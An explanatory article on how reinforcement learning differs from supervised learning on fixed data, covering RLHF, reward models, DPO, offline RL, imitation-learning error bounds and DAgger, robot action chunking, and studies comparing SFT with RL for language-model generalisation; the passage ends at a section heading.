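# Learning from environmental reward and learning from fixed data, and what happens when the reward reflects local norms

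## How does learning from reward differ from learning from fixed data?

Machine learning builds software from examples or feedback instead of hand-written rules. Two of its main branches differ in what the learner receives. In supervised learning, someone collects examples of a task done correctly before training starts, and an algorithm adjusts a model until it reproduces them and handles new cases of the same sort. The examples are fixed data because nothing the model does changes them. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores what it did, and shifts towards whatever scored well, without being given the correct answer. The word "reinforcement" comes from experimental psychology, where it means an event that follows an animal's response and makes the animal more likely to repeat it.

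Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, distinguish the two kinds of learning by what people can provide. Almost anyone can read handwriting, though few could explain how, so people can supply examples. Very few can play master-level chess or run a national power grid efficiently, but people can still score how well an attempt went.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn first from a large, fixed body of text and later from rewards. Much of that reward comes from people, such as paid labellers, users who press a thumbs-up button, or community members who praise and scold. What people approve of varies from place to place, so an agent that learns from approval can pick up local norms along with the task.

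### The agent's loop

The standard formal description is the Markov decision process, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out in full. At each step, the agent observes a state, which is the information it has about its surroundings, and takes an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in every state. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network. After a batch of steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the network, and the process repeats with the new policy.

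The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. An action's expected return can differ from its immediate reward. For example, a chess program might receive +1 only when it wins and zero on every other move, so a move that gives up a piece can have a high expected return but no immediate reward.

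A language model fits this scheme easily. In *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Wolfe explains that the text so far is the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) is the action, and the model is the policy. The reward normally arrives only after the answer is complete, so many researchers treat the whole answer as one action.

### Two objectives

Supervised training of a language model minimises the log-loss. For N recorded pairs of a prompt x and an answer y, with π(y given x) as the probability that the model assigns to the recorded answer, this is

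log-loss = −(1/N) Σ log π(yᵢ given xᵢ).

The loss is zero when the model gives every recorded answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability of any recorded answer approaches zero. Frequent answers affect the loss more than rare ones because they appear more often in the sum.

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], averaged over the runs that π itself produces.

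In the log-loss, the examples stay the same as the policy changes. J is an average over experience that the policy itself generates, so adjusting the policy also changes the data.

The updates are similar in form. Policy gradient methods, a common family, sample actions from the policy and raise or lower each action's log-probability in proportion to how far the return that followed was above or below a baseline, such as the average return. Log-loss training also changes log-probabilities, but it pushes up every recorded example with the same weight, regardless of the outcome.

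Barto and Dietterich argue that any supervised task can be turned into a reinforcement task by using the negative of the loss as the reward, though this makes the problem harder for no obvious gain. The reverse conversion generally does not work. Supervised learning tries to reconstruct a function across all the inputs likely to occur, whereas reinforcement learning seeks the single choice with the highest reward. A very poor estimate of the reward function could therefore work perfectly well if its peak is in the right place.

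### An example with two answers

Suppose a help desk has a log of past calls about one fault. Staff suggested fix A in 70% of the calls and fix B in 30%. Nobody knows that A works 40% of the time and B works 60%.

A model that minimises log-loss on this log suggests A 70% of the time and B 30%, because matching the recorded frequencies gives the lowest loss. Its success rate is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46%. An agent that maximises reward, and has tried both fixes enough times to learn which works more often, suggests B every time and succeeds in 60% of calls. This policy's log-loss on the same records is infinite, because it gives probability zero to the 70% of them that contain A.

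Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a language model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

The imitator needed only a list of what staff had suggested, without any record of whether the fixes worked. The maximiser needed an outcome for each fix, and enough outcomes to make a misleading result unlikely. After ten tries of each fix, A would still look better than B about 13% of the time, and the two would tie about 12% of the time. After fifty tries of each, A would look better about 2% of the time. A maximiser that stopped early and settled on A would succeed 40% of the time, which is worse than imitation.

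Failed trials also affect people. Here B was the better fix, and a hundred calls split evenly between the two fixes would resolve about 50 faults, slightly more than the imitator's 46. Had B worked only 10% of the time, the same hundred calls would resolve about 25, against 31 for the imitator. The agent can't tell beforehand which case applies. Barto and Dietterich attribute the difficulty to the kind of search involved. A person looking for a name in a telephone directory can stop on finding it, because they can recognize the right entry without checking the rest. Finding the better of two options requires comparing them, so the search has to include the inferior one as well. Researchers call this exploration, and how much harm it does depends on whether a failed trial means a second phone call or an injured patient.

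### Who produced the data

The contrast between learning from reward and learning from fixed data combines several differences that can vary independently. One is the source of the data. Training is on-policy when the data come from the policy being trained, and off-policy when they come from another policy. Another difference is whether data collection continues during training. Online reinforcement learning collects new experience as it trains, and many off-policy methods also do this, adding the new experience to a store of old experience. Levine and colleagues distinguish these methods from offline reinforcement learning, in which the data set is complete before training begins and the agent doesn't interact with the environment until training ends.

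The help-desk log could support offline reinforcement learning if it recorded which fixes had worked. Nearly a third of the calls used B, so the algorithm could discover B's advantage without experimenting on callers. It could not discover a fix C that staff had never suggested. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the main difficulty is that the learner does not know what untried actions would have led to and cannot check its predictions by trying them. Levine and colleagues describe these predictions as answers to "what if" questions. Standard supervised methods assume that new cases will resemble the old ones, but offline reinforcement learning aims to behave differently from the people or programs in the record, and preferably better.

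The approach still has uses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for settings where exploration would be costly, slow, dangerous or unethical, and Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, with past patients' records as the data. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, ignores the reward and uses supervised learning to copy the recorded actions. Small errors can then lead the trained system into situations that the data doesn't cover.

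Training on the answers a model produced during reinforcement learning can reproduce much of the reward's effect. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), researchers saved the answers, both right and wrong, that a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, produced during an online reinforcement learning run. They then trained a fresh copy of the same starting model on these answers in chronological order, using ordinary log-likelihood training with one update per batch and no reward. On four benchmarks, the copy's learning curve closely followed the original's, both for single attempts and for the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds. The result also held for a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, on three mathematics and science benchmarks.

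A plausible explanation is that each batch came from a policy slightly better than the copy, so the copy could improve by imitation alone. The reward was still necessary, because it had shaped the policy that generated the archive. But the result, which comes from small models and checkable questions, suggests that some of what happens during reinforcement learning is due to the stream of data an improving policy generates, rather than to the reward objective itself.

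### Whether the signal names the right answer

An agent learning from reward gets a score for the answer it gave but, unlike one learning from demonstrations, is not shown the right answer. If it scores three out of ten, it can't tell from the score what would have earned a ten. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a language model on example answers, every token has a correct value to imitate. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on training with human feedback, contrasts this with reward-based training, which scores the response as a whole and can mark a response as one to avoid.

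A score is less informative than a demonstration but much easier to obtain. Wolfe points out that the learner does not need to know how the score was produced. Reinforcement learning can use a human opinion even though the opinion has no formula that the algorithm could differentiate.

Learning from comparisons falls between learning from reward and learning from fixed data. A labeller who prefers answer 1 to answer 2 has identified the better answer, but both may be bad.

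### Reward models and KL divergence

Comparisons are the raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot read and mark every answer a model generates in training, and a second network, the reward model, stands in for them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the procedure that OpenAI used to turn its text-predictor GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT:

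1. A team of 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings.
3. The language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 without human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

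Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability:

P(labeller prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))).

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores for the same prompt matter, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. The formula also assumes that all the comparisons reflect one underlying reward, whoever made them.

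The reward model is therefore itself trained by supervised learning on fixed data. RLHF generates new answers, but the reward model scores them by a standard that stopped changing when the labellers finished work. Ouyang and colleagues say this standard reflects the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than human values in general.

A reward model is reliable only for answers somewhat like those it trained on, and a policy that chases its score too hard can drift into answers where the score means little. Developers therefore penalise distance from the starting model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which for a new policy π and a starting policy π₀ is

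KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)), summed over all possible answers y.

It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π moves probability onto answers that π₀ made rare. The full RLHF objective is then to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where β sets the price of moving away. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

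The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under π₀ times exp(r(y)/β). In the help desk example, π₀ is the imitator and the reward for each fix is its success rate.

| Price of moving, β | Share of calls where the model suggests B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 30% | 46% |
| 1 | 34% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 59% |
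| Close to 0 | 100% | 60% |

The more heavily training penalizes a model for moving away from its starting behavior, the more it keeps the habits it learned from the corpus and the less it follows the reward. A model trained with RLHF normally reflects both the corpus and the reward.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to remove the reinforcement learning stage. The formula gives the best policy for a given reward, so it can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of that policy, as β times the log-ratio of π to π₀ plus a constant that cancels in any comparison. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on stored comparisons. DPO has the same objective as RLHF, but the model learns from fixed data and generates nothing during training.

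*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why the two-stage online procedure gives the strongest results in fine-tuning when in principle it should have no advantage. Passing the comparisons through a reward model can only lose information, and sampling from the policy creates none. The best supported of the explanations examined concerns tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. On such tasks, the data are enough to learn a fairly simple checker, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well by some simple checker. If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink where judging an answer is as hard as writing it.

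### Whether learning continues after release

Despite its name, online reinforcement learning usually takes place in the laboratory, and the model's weights may never change after release. By contrast, a film recommender that retrains every night on the day's clicks keeps learning in use, even if each night's training is ordinary supervised learning.

In a plain-language guide to these terms, Lockwood classes logged thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as offline data, because the interactions took place before the training run began. That is right for any single run. If a company trains a new version on last month's ratings, releases it and collects more, each run is still offline, but the model's behaviour affects the data it later learns from. Continual learning shortens this cycle until the deployed model adjusts while people are using it.

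The table compares seven common methods on all three differences. The last column describes each method as it is usually used, but a developer can always start another round of training.

| Method | Who produced the answers or actions | What the signal contains | Does learning continue in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly people, writing for other purposes | The actual next token | No |
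| Supervised fine-tuning | People or another model, writing examples | The answer to reproduce | No |
| DPO on stored comparisons | Usually an earlier version of the model, or another model | Which of two answers a judge preferred | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Any earlier policy, human or machine | A score for the action taken | No |
| RLHF | The model in training | A reward model's score for the whole answer | No |
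| Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers | The model in training | The result of a test, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs | No |
| Continual learning from live users | The deployed model | Users' reactions, such as ratings, clicks and replies | Yes |

With automatic checks, individual verdicts do not depend on a labeller's opinion, but people still choose the tests. How far an environment can supply a reward free of human judgement is a separate question.

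Developers rarely use only one of these methods. According to the RLHF Book, a current language model typically goes through pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then preference training by RLHF or a related method such as DPO, and then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. Most of the computation has gone into pretraining on fixed text. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that made training on checkable problems widely known in 2025, used about 147,000 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to pretrain its base model. Reinforcement learning's share has been rising since.

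## What happens when a system meets situations its data did not cover?

The usual guarantee for supervised learning is about average error. A model that errs on 1% of held-out examples should err on about 1% of new cases, provided that the new cases come from the same source in the same proportions. Researchers call a change in the source or the proportions "distribution shift". Suppose one type of call makes up 1% of a help desk's log, and a model gets all of those calls wrong and every other call right, for an error rate of 1%. If such calls rise to 30% of the total, the same model will have an error rate of 30%.

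Researchers classify shifts by what has changed. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the right response to each input stays the same. In label shift, the categories change in frequency, as when one fault becomes more common but still produces the same symptoms. In concept shift, the right response to the same input changes. For example, after a software update, fix A might work where only fix B did before. A larger sample of old data may help with covariate shift if it includes more of the rare cases, but under concept shift it only adds evidence for an outdated answer. An agent that moves to a community with different customs can also face concept shift.

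### How an imitator causes its own shift

These changes can all come from outside the system, but a system that acts can also cause covariate shift itself, because its actions affect its next inputs. For example, a program might learn to steer by behaviour cloning from recordings of a skilled driver. The driver stays near the middle of the track, so the recordings contain almost no examples of how to steer back from the edge. If the program makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge, it encounters a view that was not in its data. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further out.

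Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the task lasts H steps and each bad step costs 1. In the situations that the expert meets, the imitator departs from the expert's choice with probability ε. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the imitator is in situations that the expert could also have reached, so the error rate ε applies.
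2. The chance that the first mistake falls on a given step is at most ε, so the chance of any mistake in the run is at most εH.
3. After a mistake, nothing is known about the imitator's error rate. At worst, every remaining step is bad, which costs at most H.

Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its largest possible cost gives an expected extra cost of at most εH².

With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, an imitator that corrects every error at the next step has an expected cost of 100 × 0.01 = 1. If it can never recover, a first mistake at step t costs H − t + 1, and the expected cost is

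Hε + (H−1)ε(1−ε) + (H−2)ε(1−ε)² + … + ε(1−ε)^(H−1) ≈ 37.

The bound for this case is 100, which is uninformative because it allows for every step being bad. The bound becomes more useful when errors are rarer.

| Error rate and length | Every error corrected at the next step | No recovery | Bound, εH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01, H = 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| ε = 0.001, H = 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
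| ε = 0.001, H = 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

Between the last two rows the task doubles in length. The cost doubles if the imitator can recover and nearly quadruples if it can't.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

More recordings of good driving would still leave out the edge of the track. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting data where the learner goes. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

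1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The learned policy performs the task, mistakes included. In some versions the expert takes a share of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in useless states.
3. For each state that came up, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
4. The algorithm adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
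5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

DAgger trains on the states the learner reaches, as on-policy reinforcement learning does, but it uses correct answers from an expert instead of a reward, as supervised learning does.

Its guarantee replaces εH² with roughly uεH, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 5, the bound in the first row of the table falls from 100 to 5. However, ε here is the error rate on states the learner reaches, which may be harder to keep low than the error rate on the expert's states. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u is about H and the guarantee is no better than before.

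Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. With ordinary imitation, extra laps from the human driver did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which collected one lap of data per round, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no example of getting unstuck.

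In a third test, a program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous guess as an extra clue. It got 83.6% of letters right with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger, a much smaller gain than in the earlier tests. A mistake in this task changes only a small part of the next input, since the image of the next letter stays the same whatever the program guessed before.

### Whether long tasks must be harder to imitate

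The εH² bound concerns one way of learning, but Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. For a task with S possible states and N expert runs, they constructed problems on which any learner loses at least about SH²/N. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

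The lower bound still holds if the learner can act for N runs and question the expert throughout, as in DAgger. When the learner later meets a state that came up in none of those runs, it doesn't know what the expert would do there or where each action leads, so it has to guess. In the constructed problems, a wrong guess spoils the rest of the run. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which is an improvement only where mistakes are recoverable. However, Rajaraman and colleagues also found that a learner can reduce the growth from H² to H^1.5 if it knows in advance how every action changes the state, for example from an accurate simulator.

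Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about fixed data. They studied behaviour cloning with the log-loss. For an expert who always responds to a state in the same way, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

8R · log(2M/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward in a run, M is the number of policies that the learner is choosing among, and n is the number of demonstrations. H does not appear. If the total reward is fixed, such as 1 for finishing the task, a longer task needs no more demonstrations. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to H instead of H².

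The earlier derivation adds up the chances of a mistake at each step, which overstates the risk when mistakes cluster in the same few runs. Foster and colleagues directly bound the chance of at least one mistake in a whole run. Each demonstration is a whole run, so it gives the learner more evidence when the task is longer.

The result requires that the learner's set of policies contain the expert's policy and that the learner use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. If each step has its own policy, M grows so fast with H that the quadratic dependence returns, which is why the result is consistent with that of Rajaraman and colleagues. The quadratic dependence also returns when the expert acts partly at random and every step gives reward.

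In experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, longer runs did not noticeably increase the imitator's loss. But Foster and colleagues gave the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, which ensured that it could represent the expert's behavior. There is no such guarantee when a robot learns from a person. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the loss did rise with length, apparently because longer sequences need a more complex policy.

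Under these conditions, no method of querying the expert does better than learning from recordings alone on every problem, but querying can still help greatly on some. Foster and colleagues construct a task in which the expert's first move is very hard to copy but a mistake in it is easy to correct. DAgger solves this task after a few runs, while learning from recordings alone can need arbitrarily many.

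### Continuous actions and robots

A program imitating an expert can match it exactly when choosing between left and right, but will almost always be slightly off when choosing a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is simple and the physical system tends to settle after a disturbance.

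*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the worst-case error grows as 2^H over H steps. If the robot is a distance d from where the expert would be, its policy may choose an action that is off by up to d. The two errors can add up, leaving the robot as far as 2d from the expert in the next state. After ten doublings, an error of 0.001 becomes about 1.

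Most current robot policies use action chunking: they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out several before looking again. Lazzati and colleagues find that carrying out k actions per observation lowers the worst-case error growth to about (k+1)^(H/k), if the policy predicts the whole sequence accurately. For H = 20, the growth factor falls from about a million to 121 when k = 10. For stable systems, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that fairly short chunks can stop the error from growing with the length of the task. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain behaviour cloning can avoid the problem when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. For unstable systems, however, they prove that no method that learns only from expert recordings can avoid exponential growth in the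 worst case.

A robot can do better when it carries out several actions from one observation, a method called chunking, than when it uses a new observation for each action. To study this, Lazzati and colleagues tested a policy that chooses every action afresh, but from an observation several steps old. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, this delayed policy succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 89% for chunking and 69% for a policy using only the current observation. They argue that an older observation looks more like the training data because the robot had strayed less at that point. On a task of hanging a tool, however, the delayed policy succeeded 52% of the time against 75% for chunking, which they attribute to chunking's use of several different delays at once.

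Carrying out several actions before looking again helps partly for a reason unrelated to unfamiliar states. People pause before changing direction, and a policy that sees only the present moment can't tell how long it has been pausing. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, separated this cause from compounding error on a simulated furniture-assembly task. They used one scripted expert that acted only on what the policy could see and another with pauses and hidden plans. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the first expert did best by carrying out four actions at a time, a sign of compounding error. With 200 or more, it did best by looking again after every action.

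Three rounds of a DAgger variant, with 40 corrections per round, reduced basic failures such as missed insertions. But the policy trained on the second expert still lined up the table leg over and over, because the corrections contained the same hidden timing. Longer memory helped more than the corrections did. Zeng and colleagues conclude that hidden history matters more than compounding error in this setting. Lazzati and colleagues, by contrast, found little connection between how much a task's demonstrations depended on history and how much chunking helped. Their 90 tasks had only 50 demonstrations each, which may explain part of the disagreement.

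### Why offline reinforcement learning overrates untried actions

An imitator leaves its data by accident. Offline reinforcement learning leaves it on purpose, to do better than the people in the record. Many of its algorithms train a network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The network learns to match a target that it partly computes itself:

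target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken over all actions a′ in the next state s′.

The maximum is taken over all actions, including those that nobody in the record took in that state. The network can only extrapolate the values of those actions. Some of its estimates will be too high, and taking the maximum selects these overestimates.

This happens even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose the help desk from the earlier example has ten fixes that staff never suggested, each of which would work 50% of the time. The network's estimates of their success rates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 65%. The log correctly shows that fix B works 60% of the time. In about 82% of cases, at least one untried fix will have an estimate above 60%, and the agent will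 switch from fix B to a fix that works only 50% of the time.

An offline agent can't try the overrated fix and see it fail, so the estimate stays too high. In tasks with many steps, the inflated value also raises the target for the previous step, which in turn raises the target for the step before that. With γ = 0.99, a small overestimate repeated at every step can build up to about a hundred times its original size.

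Conservative methods discourage the agent from choosing actions the record doesn't cover. Some keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, often with a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. Conservative Q-learning instead adds a term to the training loss that lowers the value estimates of actions the network rates highly and raises those of actions in the record, so an untried action has to look much better before the agent will choose it. Implicit Q-learning avoids taking a maximum over untried actions and instead estimates the value of the better recorded actions.

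Penalizing untried actions can make an agent miss improvements. If the help desk's agent subtracts 20 points from its estimate for every untried fix, a typical top guess of 65% falls to 45%, and the agent correctly stays with B. But an untried fix that works 75% of the time, and that the network rates correctly, falls to 55%, and the agent rejects it too. No penalty gets both cases right every time, because the record contains no evidence that distinguishes them.

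Offline reinforcement learning can have the same difficulty with continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential result applies to it when the data contain only expert demonstrations and the resulting policy is simple and smooth in the sense their theorem describes.

### What online learning does not cure

Learning from fresh experience corrects many of these errors, but only after the agent has made them, so it is a poor way to learn about irreversible actions. An expert's label for what to do after an unrecoverable mistake has little value, and DAgger's guarantee requires that the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Guide Your Learner* that this condition often fails where risks are high.

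Liu and colleagues have the expert take over whenever the learner's intended action would incur a loss above a threshold p. Their bound on the total loss is pH + δεH², where δ is the share of states in which the expert has to step in. With ε = 0.01, H = 100, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 6, compared with 100 for behaviour cloning. The method needs an expert available during training and a good estimate of an action's loss before the learner takes it.

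Online agents also stop getting information about states they no longer visit. Once the help desk's agent settles on fix B, it gets no more evidence about fix A. If an update makes A work 90% of the time, the agent will not find out unless it still tries A occasionally. It can also lose old skills, because later training changes the network weights that held them. Keeping the earlier data, as DAgger does, protects against this forgetting, but old labels may no longer be right.

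In RLHF, the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those the labellers compared. It can overrate an unfamiliar answer, much as a value network overrates an untried action, and training then moves the policy towards the overrated answers. This is one way overoptimisation happens. Generating more answers doesn't help, because the same reward model scores them all. Developers can instead ask labellers to compare the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on the results, which applies DAgger's idea to the reward. They have to repeat this as training continues, because each round can take the policy beyond the latest comparisons.

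## Do language models change differently when trained on reward instead of examples?

Since early 2025, researchers have tested whether language models, like DAgger's learners, benefit from training on situations they bring about themselves. They usually train one copy of a model by SFT and another by reinforcement learning, then compare the two on tasks that neither was trained on.

Some of these tests measure generalisation, which is success at a new or changed task, such as a card game with altered rules. Others measure whether the model keeps abilities it already had, such as writing code. Researchers call the loss of these abilities catastrophic forgetting, and it can be severe even in a model that generalises well.

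Besides the reward, a copy of a model trained on reward and a copy trained on examples usually differ in who wrote their training answers, how many answers they trained on, and how large their updates were. Most of the dispute is about which of these differences matters.

### A card game with changed rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In the card game, the model gets four cards and must write an equation that equals 24, using each card once. Under the rules in the prompt, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It gave compass directions in training and had to use commands such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

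Every copy of the model began with some supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each copy then received either more SFT or reinforcement learning, with the same amount of computation for both. A program checked the answers, and the model could revise an answer after seeing the program's message.

| Test condition | Starting score | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
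| Card game, new card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, new commands, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, new commands, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card game, red cards after training on black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation, other cities after training on New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered them all, although reinforcement learning's gains were small when the card game's cards had new values. Those gains also depended on letting the model revise its answers. On the text version, reinforcement learning added 5.99 points with ten attempts per hand but 0.48 points with one.

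The success of reinforcement learning also depended on how much SFT came before it. Without any SFT, the model gave long, rambling answers that earned no usable reward, and every run failed. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore performance on the new rule.

### What the examples left out

A score of 1.3% in navigation is worse than guessing among a handful of commands, which suggests that the model was no longer using the commands in the prompt. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Sokoban moves named up, down, left and right. When they then gave the moves new names, both models scored zero.

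The researchers then ran a "fake" test, in which the prompt gave the new names for the moves but the program accepted only the old ones. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%. The models could still play, but they had learned to ignore an instruction that never varied in training. When the researchers used random words for the moves in each training example, success with unfamiliar names rose to 84–92%.

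Varying the prompt did not fix every problem. The table gives Llama's results on the card game, including those for the new values Chu and colleagues had used.

| Llama's training | Face cards count 10, as in training | Face cards count 5 | Face cards count 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
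| SFT on worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

On the values 11, 12 and 13, most of the improvement came from examples that included the reasoning as well as the answer. With these examples, SFT beat reinforcement learning everywhere except with five cards. However, the reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained on the same task by reinforcement learning, so the examples contained some of what that model had learned from reward. SFT could also beat reinforcement learning easily in Sokoban with Llama, because the reinforcement learning run solved only 43% of puzzles of the kind it had trained on.

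The length of training matters too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from a larger model. They chose a base model because it has had no instruction training, which let them separate new generalisation from the retention of earlier training. After one pass through the data, mathematics had improved substantially, but results elsewhere were mixed and some had fallen, so stopping there would have suggested that SFT generalises poorly. After eight passes, several of the scores that fell at first were higher than the base model's. Coding went from 37.5% to 55.1% and graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%.

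The result depended on the training solutions and the model. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems lowered the coding score to 20.4% and the science score to 38.4%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the long solutions improved little or got worse. Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question and scores each against the group's average. SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning tests with the same problems and number of updates, but the two runs used different amounts of computation.

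### Matching the number of answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often uses one answer per question, whereas reinforcement learning generates many. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, matched the number of answers per question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning, with eight answers per problem, raised the average score on mathematics from 42.7 to 50.9 and on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did about as well on mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

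The researchers then gave SFT as many correct answers to each problem as the reinforcement learning run had produced, about 39,000 in total, which nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total number from the reinforcement learning run, brought SFT level with reinforcement learning or slightly above it. They suggest that imitating wrong answers can help because many contain correct steps. They also found that larger sets of answers included more of the rare methods for solving a problem.

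Results also depended on which model wrote the answers. With one answer per problem, training on answers from the copy trained by reinforcement learning gave better results outside mathematics than training on answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. At full scale, the best mixture took 90% of its answers from the reward-trained copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and SFT on this mixture beat reinforcement learning. As in Lin and colleagues' experiment, the best examples came mostly from a model already trained on reward.

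Part of the original gap may have come from how the answers were formatted. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Random guessing would score higher, so the scoring program probably could not parse many of the answers.

### Why on-policy training can stay near the starting model

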